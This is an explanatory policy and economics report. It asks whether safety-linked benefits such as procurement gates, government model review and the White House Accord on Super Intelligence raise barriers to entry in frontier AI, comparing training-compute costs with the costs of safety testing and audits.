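# Do safety-linked benefits raise barriers to entry when frontier AI already costs billions?

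## What are safety-linked benefits, and what counts as a barrier to entry?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Groups of these companies, sometimes together with governments, have begun to agree on safety standards. Some policy proposals would reserve advantages, called safety-linked benefits, for developers that meet such standards. Examples include the right to sell to government agencies and an official mark of approval. People disagree about whether these benefits shut out new competitors. Some think they hardly matter, since a company that can raise billions of dollars for computing can also pay for a safety audit. Others think the benefits determine which companies can raise those billions, because investors prefer challengers that can sell to the largest customers.

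A company trying to build a frontier model has four main expenses. The first is specialised chips, which it needs in very large numbers and either owns or rents from a cloud provider. The second is the buildings and large amounts of electricity needed to run the chips. The third is researchers who know how to train large models, who are scarce and whom established developers also compete to hire. The fourth is data, meaning text, code, images and examples of good answers, some of which the company licenses or pays people to write. The company spends most of this money before it has a product to sell, and it recovers little of it if the model disappoints.

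Few founders have that kind of money, so developers raise it in rounds. In a seed round, investors pay for the founding team and its early experiments. In later, larger rounds, they buy shares at a price that implies a value for the whole company. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that four senior Google researchers, including Jeff Dean, were leaving to found Discovery Loop with seed money from Radical Ventures, Khosla Ventures, Google's parent Alphabet and others. Alphabet is also supplying computing for at least the first year. At the other extreme, OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

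Investors make a new decision at each funding round, so they may pay less for a challenger's shares now if it might be ineligible for a large contract in two years.

### The kinds of benefit, and which of them exist

Safety-linked benefits take five main forms. Most are still proposals, and the rest exist in weak versions.

A general American rule tying frontier models' eligibility for government contracts to safety is still only a proposal. One version, in OpenAI's blueprint for federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), would have federal agencies ban from their own systems any frontier model that has not gone through a recognised safety evaluation, and refuse to buy products that rely on unevaluated models for sensitive work. OpenAI is an interested party, since established developers already submit models for testing to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI),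 the federal body that would run the evaluations, although the blueprint also includes a principle against locking today's industry structure into law. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique from the think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, objects that the blueprint is really a sequence of steps with unstated prerequisites, this "procurement gate" among them. OpenAI does put building up CAISI ahead of mandatory evaluation, but it gives no date for either, so the gate seems unlikely to take effect soon.

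Granting access to chips on safety grounds is also still a proposal. Export controls already limit who may buy advanced chips, but mainly by country and end use. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to prevent the early creation of superintelligence, would give a coalition of states a direct role in overseeing chips. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a technical body that would track and verify chip use for the signatory states. The treaty would cover any cluster above the equivalent of 16 H100s, a Nvidia data-centre chip. It would mainly restrict everyone rather than reward careful developers, though a coalition could use the same system to provide such rewards.

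Proposals for legal protection are narrower. Competitors that share information may risk violating antitrust law, and OpenAI wants developers to have legal certainty when they share threat intelligence, evaluation methods and lessons from incidents. It rejects blanket safe harbors, which would free a developer from responsibility for severe harm.

The sharing of security information is further along. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the Treasury and two security agencies must set up a clearinghouse, in collaboration with AI companies, to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches. The agencies must also design a voluntary scheme for reviewing models. One aim of the scheme, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national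 security*, is to give "trusted partners" secure early access to models. Partners can then repair their own systems before a model reaches everyone else. As of August the government did not plan to publish the list of partners.

Official recognition comes from the same order and is the form that worries smaller developers most. The order has the director of the National Security Agency determine which models count as "covered frontier models", using benchmarks that may be classified. On 4 August 2026 a group of large companies agreed at the White House to a framework under which a developer may hand such a model to the government for up to 30 days before release. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* stresses that Trump expressly disclaimed any authority to create licences or permits for AI models. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI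 Cybersecurity Order* (2026) focuses more on the institutions the order builds, voluntary or otherwise. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, went further and called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

According to Nolan, the framework covers closed models but not open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. The exemption could help companies that are trying to catch up, because they face fewer obstacles, but it could also hurt them if customers come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved". That harm is so far a fear, and Nolan reports no lost sales. Stronger forms of recognition are also under discussion, including a standards body proposed by Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind.

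### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The most prominent American safety coalition dates from 29 September 2026, when Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Elon Musk signed for xAI, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia.

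Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes four layers of control that the signers promised. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether a model behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment, with particular attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats, and to ensure that the models do not hack into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks this independently. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find. The signers also agreed to meet regularly to update the standards, and they acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

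A company that breaks these promises faces no penalty. Trump called the document "morally binding" and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, found no new regulatory requirement in it. Stan (2026), in *Zuckerberg drafted Trump’s AI accord, but Microsoft and Amazon didn’t sign*, reports that Zuckerberg was the accord's main author. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House lunch where the others agreed to the accord, but neither company signed.

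The original text had no timetable. On 3 December 2026, Trump's AI task force met the signers, which now include Musk's SpaceX in place of xAI, and set some dates. The companies are to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They will "aim" to have the board committee review compliance by 31 January as well. The accord remains nonbinding, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

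The accord, as reported, names no exclusive benefit for its signers and gives them no access to contracts. Nvidia signed, but the four layers have nothing to do with who gets chips. Microsoft and Amazon therefore gave up no stated privilege by staying out, and Zuckerberg spoke of "an accord that the whole industry could come to", which suggests that membership is not meant to be exclusive. The signers' possible advantages are informal. They will write the updated standards together, and a later challenger may have to follow rules that six incumbents drafted. They also expect the controls to give customers confidence, so having signed might become a selling point. Both advantages are still only possibilities, and neither gives rivals much to complain about yet.

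### Two meanings of "barrier to entry"

Whether such advantages would count as a barrier to entry depends partly on the definition, which economists have never agreed on. McAfee and Mialon (2004), in *Barriers to Entry in Antitrust Analysis*, trace the confusion to a disagreement between Joe Bain and George Stigler. In 1956, Bain defined a barrier as an advantage that established sellers have over potential entrants, measured by how far those sellers can persistently keep prices above the competitive level without attracting rivals. He found that large capital requirements were associated with high profits and concluded that these requirements were barriers. In 1968, Stigler defined a barrier as a cost of production that entrants must bear but incumbents do not. If everyone has access to the same technology, a capital requirement is not a barrier under Stigler's definition, because incumbents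 had to raise the money too.

Suppose, for illustration, that training a competitive model costs $10 billion, and that three companies have spent it and now charge well above their costs without attracting new competitors. The $10 billion is a barrier to entry in Bain's sense but not in Stigler's, because all three incumbents paid it too. Now suppose there is also a compulsory safety audit that costs $20 million. If the incumbents must pass it as well, the audit adds 0.2 percent to the existing barrier in Bain's sense and is not a barrier in Stigler's. If the incumbents are exempt, perhaps because their models came out before the rule, the audit is the only barrier in the example in Stigler's sense.

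Two people could accept every number in that example and still disagree about what keeps challengers out, because they define a barrier to entry differently. Under Bain's definition, the $10 billion counts as a barrier, and the audit is trivial by comparison. Stigler's definition excludes the $10 billion because every firm pays it, and counts only the costs that entrants alone bear. The dispute over safety-linked benefits can also come from this difference in definitions rather than from an error of fact.

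But capital can cost some companies more than others. If investors demand a higher return from an unknown challenger than from Google, only the challenger bears that extra cost, so it counts as a barrier under Stigler's definition too. A safety credential that reassured investors would reduce the extra cost only for the companies that held it.

American courts have used both definitions, with opposite results. In a 1984 case against AT&T, a federal appeals court treated the need for a large capital investment as an important barrier. Two years later, another appeals court applied Stigler's definition to the insurance industry and found no barriers. C. C. von Weizsäcker proposed a variant of Stigler's definition in 1980, under which a cost borne only by entrants is a barrier only if it also distorts the allocation of resources from society's point of view. On that definition, a safety test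 that prevents more harm than it costs is arguably not a barrier, even when incumbents escape it.

McAfee, Mialon and Williams (2004), in *What is a barrier to entry?*, tried to resolve confusion over the term by classifying barriers. An "economic barrier" is a cost that a new entrant must bear and that incumbents have never borne. An "antitrust barrier" is a cost that delays entry and so leaves society worse off than immediate entry at the same cost would. A "primary" barrier deters entry by itself, while an "ancillary" barrier only reinforces others.

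The classification is most useful for sunk costs, which a company cannot recover if it gives up. The cost of computing for a finished training run is entirely sunk, while the cost of chips is only partly sunk because a failed developer can sell them. Sunk costs are generally not an economic barrier, because incumbents also bore them when they entered. But they make failure more expensive, which gives a company that is unsure of its market a reason to wait, since it may learn whether entry would be profitable before it spends money it cannot recover. McAfee and Mialon conclude that sunk costs and uncertainty, each only an ancillary barrier on its own, can together delay entry and form a primary antitrust barrier.

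This counts against the argument that a vast computing bill makes safety conditions negligible. When Nolan wrote in August, the review framework was unpublished, and a person familiar with the White House briefing said that it lacked clear definitions of "state-of-the-art" and "national-security risk". A challenger that cannot tell whether the government will recognise its model has one more reason to hold back, and that doubt matters more when it must sink more money. The doubt would still matter little if hardly anyone valued the benefit.

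Delay also matters in itself in an industry where models improve within months. Carlton (2004), in *Why Barriers To Entry Are Barriers To Understanding*, criticised the usual definitions for leaving out time. Schmalensee (2004), in *Sunk Costs and Antitrust Barriers to Entry*, sided with Bain for antitrust purposes because American policy aims at consumer welfare. He added that sunk costs may create an antitrust barrier when they come with economies of scale, but that without such economies they may discourage entry without creating an antitrust barrier. Frontier AI seems to meet this condition, since a developer pays for a training run once and can then spread the cost over any number of customers.

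### The cost of admission and the cost of exclusion

Besides disagreeing about definitions, people in this debate tend to measure different costs. The cost of admission is the money and time an entrant must spend to obtain a safety credential. The cost of exclusion is what it loses by going without the benefit that the credential unlocks, whether it chose not to apply or was refused. Comparing an audit fee with a computing bill covers only admission, while an investor who wonders whether a challenger will ever be able to sell to the government is thinking about exclusion. The cost of exclusion can be high even when the cost of admission is low, since an inexpensive test can control access to a large market.

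The White House Accord's costs of admission and exclusion are both low at present, at least for the companies that signed. Deutscher (2026) observes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that these companies had already adopted several of its practices. A start-up with no internal audit team and no independent directors would have more to do. Staying out costs little because the text offers signatories nothing that other companies can't have. If Congress or the agencies later made the accord's four layers a condition of federal sales, the cost of admission would barely change, but the cost of exclusion would rise to the value of those sales, plus any business lost with private customers who followed the government's lead.

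Some companies may be unable to get a safety evaluation at any price. Companies that work with open-weight models, for example, do not know whether the government would accept them for the August review. The low cost of an evaluation relative to a training run does not help a company that cannot get one. If customers come to insist on reviewed models, an excluded company will lose sales however much it is willing to spend on safety, and even a modest loss of expected sales can deter an investor who was already close to declining.

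## How much does it cost to enter frontier AI development?

The claim that safety conditions hardly affect competition depends on how much a challenger must spend on computing. Published figures range from under $10 million for one model to about $50 billion a year for one company. Part of that gap comes from what people count, and the rest from what the challenger is trying to build.

### The cost of one training run

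The best-known public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI models and the chips behind them. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, priced the final training run, meaning the single large computation that produces a released model. A developer that buys its chips still owns them when the run ends, so they did not charge the whole purchase price to the model. They charged only the value that the chips lost during the run, since better chips keep arriving and make older ones worth less. They put that loss at about 28 percent a year, which gives a simple approximation:

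*chip cost of a run ≈ value of one chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32*

A chip-hour is one chip working for one hour, 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.32 is the same 28 percent loss expressed as a continuous rate. The value of a chip includes its share of the server, plus 23 percent for the network that links the servers. Electricity is an additional cost, estimated by multiplying the chip-hours by the power each chip draws, the overhead for cooling and power distribution, and the price of electricity.

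Suppose a developer trains a model for 90 days on 20,000 chips that cost $30,000 each, including their share of servers and networking. The chips lose about $48 million in value during the run, but buying them takes $600 million upfront. The gap was similar for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Cottier and colleagues estimated that its final training run cost $40 million and that the hardware cost $800 million to acquire. They consider the cost of the run a better guide to the economics of training over time, and the acquisition cost a better guide to how much capital an entrant needs. Renting avoids the upfront purchase but makes the run more expensive. Their estimates based on cloud rental rates were, on average, about twice as high as those based on owning the hardware.

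They also found that the cost of a frontier model's final training run had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. If that trend continued from GPT-4, a run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) summarised the same work in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* and concluded that only the best-funded organisations would be able to afford such runs. They added that developers would struggle to raise the money unless investors believed the returns would justify it.

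The start of 2027 is weeks away, and the public estimates are behind the forecast. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the most expensive run in Epoch's database, which by July 2026 had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4. The record has therefore grown closer to twofold a year since GPT-4, whereas growth of 2.4 times a year would have made it about 18 times GPT-4's cost. The database may miss some expensive runs, because Epoch can only estimate a model's cost when it has enough information to estimate the computing used. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in 2024 that developers would spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year, but two years later the public estimates still included no run of that size.

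### Why the final run understates the bill

Before a final training run, developers test ideas at small and medium scale, generate synthetic training data, and train models they never release. This work takes up most of their research compute, and final runs take up the rest. Slower growth in the cost of single runs therefore does not mean that entry has turned out cheaper than Epoch expected.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares spending on final training runs with total research compute spending at three companies. Epoch estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs of released models. MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers, had to disclose their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. MiniMax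 spent $141 million over a year, 22.6 percent of it on final runs, and Z.ai spent $216 million, 12.3 percent of it on final runs.

The Chinese companies disclosed only their total spending, so Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of the final training runs. They divided the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train each model by the number a chip performs per hour in practice, which is a fraction of its peak speed. They then multiplied the resulting chip-hours by an hourly rental price of $1.50 to $3.00. For example, a run of 10^25 operations on Nvidia's H800 chip at a quarter of its peak speed takes about 11 million chip-hours, which costs about $22 million at $2 an hour. The actual speeds and prices are not public, so Denain and Wu repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different plausible values to see how much the estimate could vary.

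The estimated share of research spending that went to final training runs could change considerably, particularly for MiniMax. About 40 percent of MiniMax's estimated final-run spending went to one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run could have cost anywhere between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to about 12 percent, close to the shares for Z.ai and OpenAI, but this understates the true share because the total still includes research spending on video. Z.ai's research figure covers only computing bought from outside providers and omits its own hardware. Still, no plausible correction would make final runs most of OpenAI's spending.

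In earlier work for Epoch, Cottier and colleagues (2024) assumed that all the computing for a model came to between 1.2 and 4 times the final run. But the later figures imply a multiple of about 4 for MiniMax, 8 for Z.ai and 10 for OpenAI. These multiples compare a year's research with a year's releases, so they include work on models released later or never, which an entrant has to pay for too. The cost of a final run may therefore understate the cost of entry by a factor of ten.

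Staff pay widens the gap further. Cottier and colleagues closely examined four models, including GPT-3 and GPT-4, and found that pay for research staff, including equity, made up 29 to 49 percent of development cost. Electricity made up 2 to 6 percent.

### What the leaders spend now

Denain and Wu hoped that more stock-market listings would produce better data, and Anthropic's did in October 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of the year. Most of that went to research and less than a third to serving customers, by the company's estimate. Anthropic therefore spent more than $4.4 billion on research compute in six months, nearly as much as OpenAI did in all of 2024.

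The bill then more than doubled. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter alone, or close to $40 billion a year at that pace, up from $433 million in all of 2023. The quarterly figure includes the cost of running Claude, Anthropic's model, for paying customers, so it does not measure what it costs to develop a frontier model. A challenger with no customers doesn't have that expense, and one with customers can use revenue to help cover it. Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* that compute took up 58 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the quarter.

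OpenAI is spending on a similar scale, with about $50 billion committed to compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Epoch counts five developers at the frontier of computing power in late 2025: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Anthropic and Musk's SpaceXAI. Their ranking is uncertain because Google and Meta also use their chips for other products and rent some out.

Developers also have to commit money years in advance. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic expects to spend more than $895 billion in the coming years, mostly on infrastructure, with about $448 billion due before the end of 2030. Much of its revenue depends on how much customers use its models from month to month. A challenger that wants comparable capacity has to make similar commitments with far less revenue, or build its own data centres. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*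 estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate.

A company that investors already trust may be able to raise those amounts. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as a test case and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more computing at the frontier. But Anthropic is an incumbent with billions in sales, so its experience is weak evidence of how lenders would treat a newcomer.

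### Cheaper to use, dearer to train

The price of using AI has been falling while these costs have been rising. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) describes how better chips and software have made each unit of computing much cheaper. Total spending has kept climbing because usage grows faster than the unit cost falls. Axios expected the largest cloud companies to invest nearly $700 billion in 2026.

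A lower price for answers helps a law firm that uses a model, or a start-up that builds a product on someone else's model. It does not lower the cost of training the next leading model, because the leading developers put the savings into larger training runs and more experiments. It can also make entry less attractive, since a newcomer must recover its training costs from sales at the lower price.

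The same progress in chips and software does make it cheaper to reproduce a fixed level of ability. A company trying to match last year's best model needs less computing power than the leader needed to build it. This is one reason followers, entrants that reach a level the leaders have already passed, can spend so much less.

### What it costs to follow

The other reason is that followers can skip experiments. The leaders have to try many research directions to find the few that work at scale. A company behind them can narrow its search by reading what they publish, hearing rumours, studying how their models behave, or just knowing that something is possible. It can also train on answers from a leader's model (distillation). Anthropic has accused MiniMax of doing this with more than 13 million exchanges with Claude.

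If followers do skip experiments, final runs should take a larger share of their research compute than at OpenAI. Denain and Wu tested this prediction, with mixed results. Z.ai does not fit it. MiniMax does, but mostly because of an uncertain estimate for its video model. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to draw a firm conclusion.

Total spending is more informative than how it is split. OpenAI's research compute in 2024 was about 23 times Z.ai's and 35 times MiniMax's over roughly comparable periods. A follower might split its budget much as a leader does and still spend only a small fraction as much, because it needs fewer experiments and each can be smaller. MiniMax rents all of its research compute and Z.ai appears to rent most, so neither had to buy a cluster before starting.

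Following the leaders has commercial drawbacks, however. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI, according to Epoch AI. Some of that difference must come from the Chinese market rather than model quality. Even so, an investor in a company whose research bill is 30 times smaller should not expect it to match the leaders' revenue. Distillation also works only while the leaders let followers query their models, so rivals can cut off a company that depends on this cheap method.

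### Mirendil's ten-million-dollar model

The strongest evidence for cheap entry comes from Mirendil, a San Francisco start-up that had a tiny team and did no distillation. The company, which announced a $1 billion funding round in November, says that one researcher working with AI agents pretrained a coding model, Mirendil-Base, in three and a half months with less than $10 million of compute (Mirendil, 2026). Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns patterns from a very large body of text or code.

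Mirendil's project began with an empty code repository and general open-source libraries, according to 杨 (2026) in *硅谷初创公司 Mirendil 证明：大规模预训练不再需要庞大团队*, a report on the Chinese technology site DoNews. The training data came from GitHub and public web pages, and included no licensed collections or text written by other models. Agents did more than 99 percent of the programming, experiments and debugging. The researcher set the direction, checked results and stepped in at important decisions. Mirendil stresses that the system does not yet improve itself without people.

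Mirendil tested how well the model predicts code in seven repositories outside its training data. On average, it came second to Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and ahead of base models from Nvidia, Z.ai and DeepSeek, which is a strong result for its cost. But the test measures only one ability and compares Mirendil-Base only with open-weight models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not release the base versions of their leading models, so Mirendil could not include them.

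Predicting code also falls short of doing a programmer's work. A base model continues the text it is given. It needs further training, called post-training, to follow instructions, use tools and finish long tasks, and leading developers sell models that have had a great deal of it. Benchmarks such as Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE measure how well models do this kind of work, and some followers' models score close to the leaders'. The largest model from Ornith (2026), a developer of open-source models, scored 86.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 56.0 on DeepSWE, compared with 85.0 and 59.0 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Mirendil-Base's code-prediction result is not comparable with scores on either benchmark.

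Mirendil has since post-trained the model into Fern, which can process up to 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. That is enough for days of an agent's work, a strength for large software projects. But access to Fern was still "coming soon" on 13 November, according to EconoTimes' *Mirendil Raises $1 Billion to Broaden Access to AI Research Tools* (2026), so customers could not yet compare it with the leaders' models on their own work. The cost of a model built for code also doesn't show what it would cost to build a general model that has to handle science, law or ordinary conversation as well.

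The $10 million covers only the computing for pretraining, not salaries or the post-training that produced Fern. It also leaves out what the team already knew. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Mirendil raises $1 billion to automate AI research* (2026), chief executive Behnam Neyshabur and co-founder Harsh Mehta worked on mathematical reasoning and coding for Google's Gemini models before moving to Anthropic, where Mehta led an effort to automate AI research. They arguably learned what works from experiments that larger companies had paid for.

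Mirendil has mainly saved on labour. Specialist staff made up as much as half of development cost in Epoch's 2024 estimates, and agents can now do much of that work. Mirendil concludes that computing, data and the researcher's judgement will become the scarce inputs instead. If so, small teams will find it much easier to start, but a company that wants to catch up with the leaders will still need as many chips as they have, and will spend an even larger share of its budget on computing. Mirendil is training two larger versions of the model.

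### Three kinds of entry

A challenger's computing bill depends mainly on whether it tries to match the leaders, follow them at a distance, or specialise in one field. Matching the leaders means building general models at the highest current level. In a single field, such as code or video, a smaller model may be good enough to sell. A company may move from one strategy to another, but it is a frontier developer only if it matches the leaders.

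The choice matters for the dispute over safety conditions because a fixed cost is a much heavier burden for a small specialist than for a company trying to match the leaders. The hypothetical $20 million audit from the discussion of barriers was trivial next to a $10 billion bill, but it would be more than twice the computing cost of pretraining Mirendil-Base. The argument that computing dwarfs all other costs is therefore strong for companies trying to match the leaders but much weaker for small specialists, at least where the same rules cover both.

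The ranges below are rough and cover only computing. The upper figure for followers assumes that Z.ai's computing bill has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year in the two years since the middle of its reporting period. Cottier and colleagues found that growth rate for the cost of frontier training runs.

| Kind of entry | Computing cost | Basis for the range |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the leaders | About $9 billion to $50 billion a year | Low: Anthropic's research compute at its pace in the first half of 2026. High: OpenAI's commitment for 2026, which includes serving customers. |
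| Following the leaders | About $140 million to $1.2 billion a year | Low: MiniMax's research compute in 2024–25. High: Z.ai's in 2024–25, adjusted for growth. |
| Specialising | Under $10 million to about $50 million per model, before most experiments | Low: pretraining of Mirendil-Base. High: upper estimate for MiniMax's video model Hailuo 02. |

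## How much does a safety credential cost?

To earn a safety credential, a developer typically has to test its models, document how it manages risk, and let an outsider check the work. Several writers estimate that this costs about one percent as much as training a frontier model, or much less. That share depends heavily on whose training costs they use, and their dollar estimates range from about $235,000 to $250 million.

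### The case that the cost is negligible

*The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety* (Wilson, 2024) makes a simple comparison between the cost of testing a model for safety and the cost of training it. Claudia Wilson, an analyst at the Center for AI Policy, wanted Congress to require companies to test their most powerful models before release. Such tests include red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave, and human uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps someone with a dangerous task such as building a bomb. Wilson estimated that a high-quality set of tests would cost about $235,000. That would have added 0.12 percent to the estimated $191 million cost of training Google's Gemini and 0.3 percent to the $78 million cost of training GPT-4.

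Wilson concluded that testing is "too inexpensive to lead to regulatory capture", in which rules end up serving established companies. She agreed that a few companies were coming to dominate the market, but blamed the cost of training. Her argument does not depend on the exact training figures. Her training cost for GPT-4 is nearly twice the estimate by Cottier and colleagues, who assumed OpenAI owned its chips, but the share is still only 0.6 percent on their figure.

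Scott Alexander reached a similar share in his 2025 Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He guessed that METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test models for dangerous abilities, spend $5 million and $15 million a year. Because large companies pay higher salaries, he allowed $25 million for OpenAI to do the same work itself. He guessed that GPT-6, then unreleased, would cost $25 billion to $75 billion to train, so testing would be at most 0.1 percent of the total. People at AI companies told him that most of the cost would come from complexity, personnel and delay, and suggested 1 percent instead. He thought that the next likely demands, outside audits and a way to verify where chips are, might add another 1 percent.

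### Whose bill to compare it with

Alexander's guess for GPT-6 looks far too high for one model. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to all its computing in 2026, including serving customers. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of how far countries can build their own frontier AI, reports estimates of hundreds of millions of dollars for each of this year's frontier training programmes. Alexander's $25 million would be 5 percent of a $500 million final training run, fifty times the share he gave.

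But a company trying to match the leaders also has to pay for all its experiments, so the final run alone is the wrong comparison. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent on research compute at a rate of about $9 billion a year, and $25 million is 0.3 percent of that. OpenAI's total costs in 2025 were $34 billion, according to the accounts discussed in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, so $25 million is 0.07 percent of them. Alexander overestimated the price of a single model, but his conclusion holds for companies of this size.

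A start-up has much less to spend. If it has just raised $1 billion, the same $25 million is 2.5 percent of the round. The round is the best comparison for a company with little revenue, since that money has to pay for everything until investors put in more. If the money must last two years and the company repeats the testing each year, the total is $50 million, or 5 percent of the round.

For a small specialist, the result is absurd. Pretraining Mirendil-Base took less than $10 million of computing, so $25 million of testing would be more than 250 percent of that bill. Part of the problem is the $25 million figure, which would pay for a year's work at two whole testing organisations. A regulator is unlikely to require that much testing from a project with one researcher. Wilson's $235,000 is a more plausible price for testing one small model, and is about 2.4 percent of $10 million.

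| What the entrant is spending | Wilson's $235,000 | Alexander's $25 million |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million: pretraining one specialised model | 2.4% | 250% |
| $141 million: a follower's research compute for a year (MiniMax) | 0.2% | 18% |
| $500 million: one final training run at the frontier | 0.05% | 5% |
| $1 billion: a start-up's funding round | 0.02% | 2.5% |
| $9 billion: a leader's research compute for a year (Anthropic) | 0.003% | 0.3% |

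Mirendil appears in this table twice because it trained the $10 million model and also raised $1 billion. An investor deciding whether to fund the company would care about the credential's cost as a share of the funding round. The credential's cost relative to the model's matters more to a team without such backing, or to a company deciding whether to release a small model.

### A tax or a speed limit

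These calculations treat safety work as a separate expense. Rohit Krishnan objected to this in Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*. Hiring evaluators adds only 1 or 2 percent if everyone else works as before, and Krishnan thinks no organisation works like that. He argues that people have to coordinate with the evaluators, so each round of improvement takes longer. His example is Facebook's legal department, which has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees, or 2.5 percent, but in his view slows the business by far more. He inferred the 2,000 from an older count of lawyers and has no measurement of the slowdown.

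Alexander replied in the comments on Strange Loop Canon that this friction is what he had called "complexity, personnel, and delay". He had already multiplied by ten to allow for it, so adding more would count it twice. Krishnan accepted 1 to 2 percent as an insider's view of the extra cost, but said that Alexander was modelling friction as a tax, whereas he was modelling it as a structural limit on speed, whose effect need not be proportional to the money spent.

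Suppose a team completes a round of experiments every five weeks, and each round makes its model 5 percent better by some measure. Now suppose a new approval step takes one employee an afternoon but adds a week to each round. The team would complete about 8.7 rounds a year instead of 10.4, and its model would end the year about 8 percent worse than it would have been without the delay.

Alexander is right that nobody should count the same friction twice, but a factor of ten may not be enough. His allowance, one percent of his lowest figure for GPT-6, is $250 million. OpenAI's computing commitment for 2026 works out at nearly $140 million a day, so the allowance would cover less than two days of it. A day's delay costs much less than a day's computing, because chips can do other work while a reviewer reads a report, but the allowance would still run out quickly if reviews held up releases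 for weeks. It also rests on informal opinions from people at established companies, who may not know what a start-up would face.

Figures from other industries partly support each of them. Cullen O'Keefe and Kevin Frazier collect several in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*. By one estimate, the average firm spends 1.34 percent of its labour costs on regulatory tasks, which is close to Alexander's number. In nuclear plants, however, quality-assurance requirements account for an estimated 23 percent of the cost of concrete and 41 percent of the cost of steel. Regulation there has raised the price of the plant itself, so counting compliance staff would miss most of the effect. Current AI safety rules mostly require documents and tests, which makes them more like the average firm's paperwork than like nuclear construction.

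Krishnan and Alexander were also arguing about a race in which the rules would apply to American companies but not Chinese ones. An entrant and an incumbent in the same country would both slow down, so the entrant would lose ground only if it slowed down more. A small team has fewer people to coordinate, but it probably has no compliance staff, so its researchers would have to do the compliance work.

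### What current duties require

Illinois has the most demanding of the American state laws. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Another law firm's guide, Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), sets out the duties of large developers:

- publish a framework that explains how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risks, and follow it
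- send the state a summary, usually every three months, of the risks from using its models internally
- report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 if people are in imminent danger
- hire an independent auditor every year, then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report
- help pay the state's costs of running the system.

California's SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a framework every year, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, but neither California nor New York requires an audit.

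In the Illinois audit, which becomes compulsory in 2028, the auditor checks whether a developer has kept to its own framework but does not judge the model's abilities or the quality of its safeguards. *Show Your Work*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls the audit "relatively modest" for this reason. An auditor can probably do much of the work from documents and interviews. Deeper audits would cost more. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal on the website of the research group GovAI, describes four levels of assurance, with higher levels giving greater confidence in the findings.

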